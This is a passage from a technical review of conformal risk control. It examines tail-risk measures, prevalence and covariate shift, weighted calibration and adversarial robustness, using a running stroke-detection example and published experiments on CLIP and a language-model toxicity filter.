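With λ = 0.2, the filter keeps only A and the loss is 0. With λ = 0.7, it keeps A, B and C, and the loss is 0.5. The machine wrongly ranks B as safer than C, but the loss never falls as λ rises, because adding a response can't lower the worst rating. Calibration therefore works even if the machine scores are poor. Since the loss is the worst rating in the set, the system can return any response the filter keeps.

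Chen and colleagues estimate CVaR from the calibration prompts at each value of λ and add a margin equal to a normal quantile (1.28 for δ = 0.1) times the standard error. They choose the largest λ for which this upper bound is at most c at that value and all smaller ones. They describe their bounds as tighter than earlier ones. New prompts need no human ratings. A strict limit makes the filter reject more responses, so the model must decline more often or generate more candidates. Declining has zero loss, so the limit on CVaR doesn't restrict how often the model declines.

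Their introduction promises finite-sample guarantees, but the theorem for this method holds only as the number of prompts grows without limit. The difference matters for rare harms. In the running example, suppose the class miss rate is 10%, so that one case in 2,000 is a missed dangerous case. About 37% of calibration sets with 1,999 cases would then contain no such miss. If the worst 1% of cases in such a set were all ordinary misses, the estimated CVaR would be 1 with a standard error of zero, although the true value would be about 6. A nominal 90% bound would fail for more than a third of calibration sets. (The theorem assumes continuous losses, so it doesn't strictly cover this example, but a continuous loss with rare severe values causes the same difficulty.)

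### Weighting the tail gradually

CVaR gives equal weight to every loss in the tail and none to the rest. Spectral risk measures generalise it by allowing any weights that never decrease as losses grow.

In *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, Eom and Ersal (2026) weight each calibration loss based on its rank in the loss distribution and apply a weighted version of CRC. They assign the largest possible weight to the unseen case. Their theory assumes the true distribution is known, but they estimate the ranks from separate data and rely on simulations to check that the estimate is good enough. In simulated driving around obstacles, their controller was safer than an existing risk-aware controller when both had the wrong model of the uncertainty.

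In *Spectral Conformal Risk Control*, Esfeh, Yan and colleagues (2026) build on Snell and Griffiths' method, which treats the share of future cases between neighbouring calibration losses as unknown. They draw these shares at random 5,000 times, give more weight to the largest losses, and accept a threshold if at least 95% of the resulting risks appear to be within the limit.

The proof assumes an oracle that reports where the calibration losses fall in the true distribution. A developer does not have this information, so the algorithm replaces the oracle with random draws, which Esfeh and colleagues call a numerical approximation. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the practical method than the theorem is.

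The experiments tested the method on image collections using CLIP, a model that matches images to written labels. The loss was 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and the results are averages over limits of 0.1 and 0.05. The mixture weights the mean at 95% and CVaR at 5%.

| Images | Split conformal: set size | Mixture: set size | CVaR, worst 10%: set size | CVaR, worst 10%: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
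| ImageNet | 4.8 | 8.8 | 101.0 | 99.5% |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 1.8 | 3.6 | 55.3 | 99.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.6 | 47.0 | 623.2 | 99.5% |

The CVaR sets are so large because, with a 0/1 loss, CVaR over the worst 10% is ten times the miss rate, up to a maximum of 1. A limit of 0.1 therefore requires 99% coverage, and a limit of 0.05 requires 99.5%. A user could request the same coverage directly from split conformal prediction. The same is true of the mixture, which is 1.45 times the miss rate when the miss rate is at most 10%.

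Some of the numbers in *Spectral Conformal Risk Control* need caution. For one adapted version of CLIP, it reports 92.8% coverage and a CVaR of 0.053 for split conformal prediction. With a 0/1 loss, these can't both be right, because 92.8% coverage means an average loss of 0.072, and the worst losses can't average less than that. In another experiment, on a standard ImageNet classifier with a limit of 0.01 on the average loss, the method's sets contained all 1,000 labels even with 5,000 calibration images, while split conformal prediction needed about 26 labels. The method tests only a few hundred evenly spaced thresholds, and probably none fell between too strict and too loose.

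### Does a tail limit protect a rare class?

None of these experiments reports the miss rate of a rare, costly class. The running example, in which 50 of 10,000 cases are dangerous, shows what each limit implies.

#### A limit on the 99th percentile

Suppose the user requires the 99th percentile of the loss to be at most 1, the loss for an ordinary miss. Up to 100 of the 10,000 cases can then have a loss above 1. Only the 50 dangerous cases can have a loss that large, so the system could miss all of them and still meet the requirement. A system that always returned an empty set would also meet it.

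The limit affects the dangerous class only if it applies beyond the 99.5th percentile. At the 99.95th percentile, at most five cases may have a loss above 1, so m is at most 10%. The CRC rule is then the same as the rule for the separate dangerous-class risk in the section on class guarantees, and it also needs at least 1,999 calibration cases.

#### CVaR with a 0/1 loss

The worst 1% contains 100 cases. If every miss has a loss of 1, CVaR is the number of misses divided by 100, up to a maximum of 1. A limit of 0.5 allows 50 misses, and all of them can be dangerous. A limit of 0.05 allows five, which protects the class, but ordinary CRC with α = 0.0005 does too. CVaR doesn't distinguish dangerous misses from ordinary ones when both have the same loss.

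#### CVaR with a loss of 100

If a dangerous miss has a loss of 100, the worst 100 cases include every dangerous miss. These 50m misses have a total loss of 5,000m, so CVaR is at least 50m. Any CVaR limit c below 50 therefore caps the class miss rate at c/50, which is 10% when c = 5. Ordinary misses can fill the rest of the worst 100 cases, but they add at most 1 to CVaR, however many there are.

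| Dangerous cases missed | Other cases missed | Average loss | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.05 | 4.96 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 4 | 9,950 | 1.035 | 4.96 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 50 |

The first three systems have the same average loss, but CVaR separates the one that misses no dangerous cases from the other two. This partly answers the objection that CRC lets the prevention of many small harms offset a large one. Under CVaR, preventing 100 ordinary misses doesn't offset another dangerous miss if enough ordinary misses remain to fill the tail.

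The drawback is that the fourth system meets a limit of 5 even though it misses every ordinary case. A system that returned {stroke} for every scan would also meet it, with a CVaR of 1. A user who wants informative sets therefore needs a second limit, on either the average loss or coverage. Because the transformed CVaR loss is an ordinary expected loss, the developer can calibrate a threshold for each limit separately and use the larger one.

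#### Choosing the tail fraction

For a class with prevalence π and loss L, a CVaR limit c below L implies

m ≤ c × τ/(π × L).

This is the earlier CRC bound with α replaced by c × τ. With c = 5 and L = 100, the tail fraction determines how much protection the dangerous class gets.

| Tail fraction τ | Cases in the tail | Bound on m | Minimum calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 100% (no protection) | 199 |
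| 5% | 500 | 50% | 399 |
| 1% | 100 | 10% | 1,999 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 5% | 3,999 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1% | 19,999 |

A tail measure therefore protects against a severe outcome only if the loss reflects its severity and the user accounts for its prevalence when choosing τ and c. A tail fraction of 1% that works for stroke fails for an equally harmful condition that is a tenth as common. With c = 5, the bound for that condition is 100%, because missing all five cases adds only 5 to CVaR. Calibrating on each class separately avoids this dependence on prevalence.

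### The data a tail limit requires

The minimum calibration sizes in the table are the same as those ordinary CRC needs for these bounds on m. Dividing losses by τ makes the limit apply to the tail, but it also increases the loss the rule assumes for the unseen case. With τ = 0.01 and t = 0, a loss bound of 100 becomes 10,000.

Raising t from 0 to 1 stops ordinary misses from counting towards the limit, but it requires more calibration data. At t = 0 and c = 5, the method is exactly CRC with α = 0.05, so ordinary misses use up part of the limit. With 9,999 calibration cases, it allows four dangerous misses if there are no ordinary ones, three if there are 100, and none if there are 400. At t = 1, the rule allows three dangerous misses however many ordinary ones there are, but the minimum calibration set rises from 1,999 to 2,474 cases.

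High-probability bounds can need far more data, depending on how they allocate uncertainty across the distribution. Chen and colleagues describe a simple version based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which allows the same error at every quantile:

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

With 9,999 cases and δ = 0.1, the error is about 1.2 percentage points, so the bound must allow for 1.2% of future cases having the maximum loss of 100. Those cases would fill the entire worst 1%, so the upper bound on CVaR is 100 even if the system missed nothing in calibration. Lowering that bound to 5 takes about six million cases, whereas the exact binomial bound described earlier certifies the corresponding 10% class miss rate with about 4,600. Chen and colleagues also consider a bound based on the Berk–Jones statistic, which allows less error near the extremes of the distribution and therefore needs far fewer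 cases to limit tail losses.

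## When the mix of cases changes or an adversary chooses them

All of these calibration methods rely on exchangeability, so a CRC limit on the average loss holds only for the mix of cases in the calibration data. Suppose a hospital calibrates at α = 0.05 and its system's only errors are missing 10% of the dangerous class, so its average loss equals the limit. The hospital then becomes the regional stroke centre, and the dangerous class grows from 0.5% of cases to 5%.

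| | Calibration mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases in 10,000 | 50 | 500 |
| Dangerous cases missed at m = 10% | 5 | 50 |
| Contribution to the risk | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The average loss is now ten times the limit, although the classifier and the threshold have not changed. To bring the loss back to 0.05, the hospital would have to lower the class miss rate to 1%.

### Changed prevalence and changed appearance

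Statisticians call this change label shift if the proportions of the classes change but the distribution of cases within each class stays the same. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that Mondrian calibration keeps its guarantee under label shift. The guarantee holds because each threshold depends only on cases from its own class.

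*Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) shows the difference on CIFAR photographs. The calibration set of 2,000 images was 10% birds, 30% cats and 60% dogs, while each test batch had two birds, three cats and no dogs. Over 1,000 repetitions, calibration on all classes together could fall far short of the target coverage, while calibration by class met it.

The class guarantee limits the miss rate but not the number of misses, so a 10% limit would still allow the 50 missed strokes at the new stroke centre.

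The class guarantee also fails if the cases within a class change. In the earlier Mondrian example, a probability threshold of 0.03 for stroke covered nine of the ten calibration strokes. Suppose a new scanner produces fainter images and the classifier's probability for each stroke falls by half. The same threshold then covers only seven of the ten. A stroke centre might also receive different kinds of stroke from those in its archive, so the prevalence of stroke and the cases within the class could change together.

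### Reweighting by a known ratio

CRC can correct for a shift if the developer knows how much more or less common each kind of case has become. Angelopoulos and colleagues multiply each calibration loss by the likelihood ratio w, the probability of such a case in the new population divided by its probability in the calibration population. The average weighted loss in the calibration population then equals the average loss in the new one. Applying the ordinary CRC rule to the weighted losses therefore limits the risk in the new population, if w has a known upper bound.

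Under label shift, w is a class's prevalence in the new mix divided by its prevalence in the calibration data. At the stroke centre, w is 0.05/0.005 = 10 for dangerous cases and 0.95/0.995 ≈ 0.955 for all others. The weighted loss of a dangerous miss, and therefore the loss bound B, rises to 1,000. The smallest usable calibration set then grows from 1,999 cases to 19,999, about 100 of them dangerous. Mondrian calibration needs almost the same number of dangerous cases, 99, to guarantee the 1% miss rate that the new mix requires.

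Covariate shift is a different assumption. The mix of inputs changes, but the chance of each label for a given input stays the same. The ratio then depends only on the input x, and Angelopoulos and colleagues choose a separate threshold for each new case, the smallest λ for which

[Σ w(xᵢ) × Lᵢ(λ) + w(x) × B] / [Σ w(xᵢ) + w(x)] ≤ α,

where the sums run over the calibration cases. This version doesn't need an upper bound on w, but a case with a large ratio gets a large set. Take the earlier hospital that calibrates on scans of which half are from infants and then sees only 5% infants. The ratio is 0.1 for an infant and 1.9 for anyone else. With B = 100 and α = 0.05, a threshold for an infant needs about 200 calibration cases, but a threshold for an older patient needs about 3,800. If the hospital has 1,999, every set for an older patient contains every label, and those patients are now 95%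 of the total.

*Generalization and Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, by Zecchin, Hellström and colleagues (2025), bounds the average set size, and the bound grows with the largest ratio. They tested the method by locating radio transmitters between Antwerp and Ghent from the signals at 137 base stations. A group of stations was off half the time in the calibration data and up to 90% of the time in the test data, so the largest ratio was only 1.8. With 500 calibration cases, the shift barely affected the size of the predicted regions, but with 100 cases it made them much larger.

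#### Choosing the wrong kind of shift

Covariate shift is a convenient assumption because a developer with unlabelled scans from the new population can estimate how the inputs have changed, but the assumption can be badly wrong for a rare class. In the earlier example, 50 dangerous scans look exactly like 2,450 ordinary ones. If the dangerous class becomes ten times as common and nothing else about it changes, a sample of the same size contains 500 dangerous scans and about 2,339 ordinary ones with this appearance. Such scans rise from 25% of the total to about 28.4%, so a method that uses only the images gives each of them a weight of about 1.14. The correct weight for the dangerous ones is 10, so the method understates the dangerous class's contribution to the new risk almost ninefold.

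The covariate-shift assumption also permits changes within a class. In *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025) show that reweighting the inputs generally changes the distribution of inputs within each class. Class thresholds may therefore not remain valid after a covariate shift.

### Errors from estimated weights

The theorems for weighted CRC assume that the ratio is known, but practitioners usually have to estimate it. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from new ones, but leave a full study of estimated weights to later work. In 2026, Lou and Luo still describe the case with estimated weights as open.

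Suppose the stroke centre estimates its new prevalence at 2.5% when the true figure is 5%. It then gives dangerous cases a weight of 5 instead of 10, and a calibration that appears to limit the risk to 0.05 allows a true risk of almost 0.1. If the centre estimates the prevalence by labelling 200 new scans, there is about a 6% chance that five or fewer of them are dangerous, which would give an estimate of 2.5% or lower.

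Large ratios make the weighted average unstable, because a few calibration cases then determine most of it. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* notes that capping the weights reduces this variability but generally biases the risk estimate. If a dangerous class has become more common, the capped estimate is too low. Capping the weight of 10 at 5 has the same effect as the mistaken prevalence estimate.

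Another approach, rejection sampling, discards calibration cases at random until the remainder matches the new population. If the largest ratio is 10, it keeps only about a tenth of the data. Almeida and colleagues keep every case and weight its loss, using a confidence bound that adapts to the variance of the losses. Their method controlled the false-positive rate in a synthetic fraud-detection task and was less conservative than rejection sampling. It also gave smaller prediction sets in an image task, but its guarantee requires covariate shift, which might not hold in that task.

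### The total-variation bound

For shifts of unknown form, Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound on how much ordinary, unweighted CRC can deteriorate. It uses the total-variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If Zᵢ is the i-th calibration case and Z_new is the new case, then

E[L_new(λ̂)] ≤ α + B × Σ TV(Zᵢ, Z_new).

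The sum runs over all n calibration cases and isn't divided by n. The proof replaces the calibration cases with draws from the new population, for which the CRC theorem holds. Replacing a case changes the joint distribution by at most that case's distance in the sum, and so changes the expected loss by at most B times that distance.

At the stroke centre, the distance is 0.05 − 0.005 = 0.045 for each calibration case. With 1,999 cases and B = 100, the bound is 0.05 + 100 × 1,999 × 0.045, or almost 9,000, although no loss can exceed 100. Collecting more calibration data would increase the bound further. To keep the added term at 0.05, the distance would have to be at most one in four million.

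In *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023) replace the sum with a weighted average. They also measure the distance differently, by comparing the whole sequence of cases with the sequence after a calibration case and the new case swap places. For a loss between 0 and B, their bound is

α + B × Σ w̃ᵢ × TV(sequence, sequence with case i swapped),

where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(1 + Σ wⱼ) and the developer fixes each weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 in advance. With all weights equal to 1, the distance in the example is again 0.045, and the bound is about 4.55. This is a huge improvement on 9,000, but still of little use to someone who asked for 0.05.

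A simpler calculation gives a tighter bound. For independent cases, if no kind of case has become more than ten times as common, the expected loss can't exceed 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The total-variation bound is so much higher because it assumes the system misses every additional dangerous case instead of a tenth of them. Even a rise in prevalence from 0.5% to 0.55% doubles the total-variation bound from 0.05 to 0.1, while the true contribution of the dangerous class rises only to 0.055.

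Farinhas and colleagues suggest giving less weight to calibration cases that are likely to differ from the new one, such as old records. In a simulated time series, they reduced the weight by 1% for each step into the past. The weights then add up to at most 99, so even a long archive is effectively no larger than 99 cases. That is workable when the largest loss is 1, as in their simulation. With a largest loss of B = 100 and α = 0.05, the rule needs a total weight of at least 1,999, so no threshold would qualify. To reach that total, the hospital could reduce the weights by only about 0.05% per step, so the threshold would adapt slowly to a changed population.

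### An audit of vision-language models

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, measured what happens to individual classes when the images change. They tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which classify images without training on the particular classes. They set thresholds for 90% coverage using half of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, then applied the same thresholds to other image collections. Every miss counted equally, so CRC would have chosen the same shared threshold.

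On ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings for each of 1,000 classes, marginal coverage was about 86% for all three models, four points below the 90% target. Coverage varied widely between classes, falling below 70% for 10% to 12% of them and to zero for the worst. With 50 images, a class with true coverage of 90% would almost never fall below 70% by chance.

Sharma and Dutta then tried several repairs. The results for CLIP on ImageNet-Sketch were:

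| Calibration | Information about the sketches | Marginal coverage | Worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | None | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Class thresholds from ImageNet photographs | None | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Clustered classes | None | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT | Unlabelled sketches | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| Class thresholds from sketches | Labelled sketches | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

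On ordinary ImageNet photographs, class thresholds raised the worst class's coverage from about 20% to between 52% and 55%. On the sketches, they did almost nothing for the worst classes, although they produced the largest sets in the table. The thresholds that classes needed for photographs barely correlated with those they needed for sketches (rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.20), so many of the extra labels went to classes that didn't need them.

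Conf-OT uses unlabelled sketches to realign the model's scores. It brought marginal coverage back to nearly 90%, which on its own would have suggested that the problem was solved. Raising the shared threshold's coverage target to 99.9% increased coverage of CLIP's worst class to only 31%, with prediction sets of 453 labels.

Thresholds from labelled sketches helped most, with 75% coverage for the worst class. Part of the shortfall from the 90% target is expected by chance, because the lowest of 1,000 measured coverages would fall well below 90% even if every class met the target. However, the method needs many labels. With 15 labelled sketches per class, or 15,000 in total, coverage for the worst class was only about 53%. With five or fewer per class, every threshold was infinite, because a 90% target requires at least nine cases per class.

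#### Why the developer can't see the failing classes

The failing classes were mostly those that the model no longer recognised. A class's coverage on the sketches correlated at about 0.7 with the model's accuracy on those sketches, but for CLIP it correlated at only 0.14 with accuracy on photographs of the same class. None of Sharma and Dutta's measurements on photographs predicted well which classes would fail.

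Using the model's own guesses as labels made matters worse. Marginal coverage dropped to between 61% and 71%, and more than a third of classes fell below the floor. A class that the model rarely recognises gets few correct guesses, so its new threshold comes from mislabelled images.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows theoretically that if inputs and labels can change together without restriction, no method can always find the right threshold for every class without labels from the new population. For example, the same unlabelled scans might contain strokes that look like the old ones or strokes that look normal, and each case would need a different stroke threshold.

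Larger models didn't remove the problem. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches rose from 48% for its smallest version to 61% for its largest, but the share of classes below the floor stayed between 10% and 13% across the three model families.

The classes in ImageNet-Sketch are neither rare nor dangerous, and a change from photographs to drawings is much larger than a change of scanner, so the audit is poor evidence of how far a hospital's stroke coverage would fall. It is better evidence that coverage can fail completely in some classes while marginal coverage falls modestly, and that class thresholds don't protect a class whose appearance has changed.

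### An attacker who alters each input

An attacker might add noise to a scan, too faint for a doctor to notice, that lowers the classifier's probability for stroke. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend CRC to such attacks when the possible changes have a known limit, such as a maximum change ε to each pixel. They replace the loss for each calibration case with the highest loss that any permitted change could cause:

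L_adv(λ) = maximum of L(λ) over all permitted changes.

If the original loss never rises with λ, L_adv doesn't either, so the ordinary CRC rule applies and the expected value of L_adv on a new case is at most α. This bound holds even if the attacker sees the scan and the threshold before choosing the change, because L_adv is already the loss under the most harmful change.

The guarantee applies to a single new case, not just to the average loss over time. But it averages over possible cases and calibration sets, so it doesn't promise that any particular scan is safe. The earlier bound on the class miss rate also applies to successful attacks, so at α = 0.5 an attacker could succeed with every dangerous case in the running example. A hospital can directly limit the share of strokes that are vulnerable to attack by applying the same worst-case loss to strokes alone.

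The guarantee also requires that cases arrive at random, not by the attacker's choice. If 10% of strokes are vulnerable and the attacker can send the system only those, the miss rate is 100%.

The maximum is also hard to compute, because a scan can be changed in far too many ways to test each one. Running a known attack gives only a lower bound on the worst loss, since a stronger attack might do more damage. The guarantee requires the true maximum or an upper bound on it. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this guarantee but don't test it in their experiments.

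### An adversary who chooses the sequence

An adversary who chooses the cases breaks exchangeability completely. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* handles this by adjusting the threshold λ as cases arrive. It targets CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction τ of cases. In each round, the system sets λ, the adversary responds with any bounded loss function, and the system observes its loss. Here a larger λ is more permissive, as in the earlier toxicity filter.

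The algorithm keeps a running value of t, the auxiliary number in the CVaR formula, and after each case it updates the threshold:

new λ = old λ − γ × [t + max(L − t, 0)/τ − c],

where c is the CVaR limit and γ is a step size. A large loss makes the next threshold stricter, and a run of small losses gradually relaxes it. A second update moves t towards the value that would have given the lowest CVaR estimate on the losses so far.

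After T rounds, the CVaR of the losses that actually occurred is at most

c + C/√T,

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on T or on the adversary's choices. This holds for every sequence, with no assumption about where the cases come from. But it holds only over time. The system reacts after a loss has occurred, so it can't protect the first patient with a new kind of stroke. Nor does it limit how the losses cluster, and an adversary could concentrate all the allowed misses in one week or one clinic.

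The constant matters greatly for rare outcomes. Suppose the target is the worst 1% of cases, losses range from 0 to 100, and the limit is 5, which would cap misses at 10% of the dangerous class in the running example. With the constants in the paper's proof, the bound falls below 100, the largest possible loss, only after more than seven million cases. A hospital with 10,000 cases therefore gets no protection from the theorem, though the constants are worst-case values and the method may do far better in practice.

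The experiments used a larger tail, the worst 15%. In one of them, the system filtered toxic responses from Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model, with a CVaR limit of 0.1. In two of the three test conditions, the researchers selected more toxic responses over time, in one case with sudden jumps. The realised CVaR stayed close to the limit in all three. A fixed threshold kept it well below the limit but made the filter much too strict, so the experiment is stronger evidence that adjusting the threshold avoids unnecessary filtering than that it improves protection. The toxicity also followed a schedule, whereas the theorem allows an adversary who reacts to each threshold.

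In a second experiment, the system divided money between US shares and Treasury bonds from 1991 to 2025. Its long-run average CVaR stayed near the limit of 1%, but CVaR over 180-day windows rose modestly during episodes such as the 2008 financial crisis. This is consistent with a guarantee over the whole sequence but not over each part of it.

The update also needs the loss from every round. An investor learns each day's loss at the close of trading, but a hospital that sends a stroke patient home may learn of the mistake weeks later or never. If the hospital records the unknown outcome as a loss of zero, the algorithm relaxes the threshold after a missed stroke.
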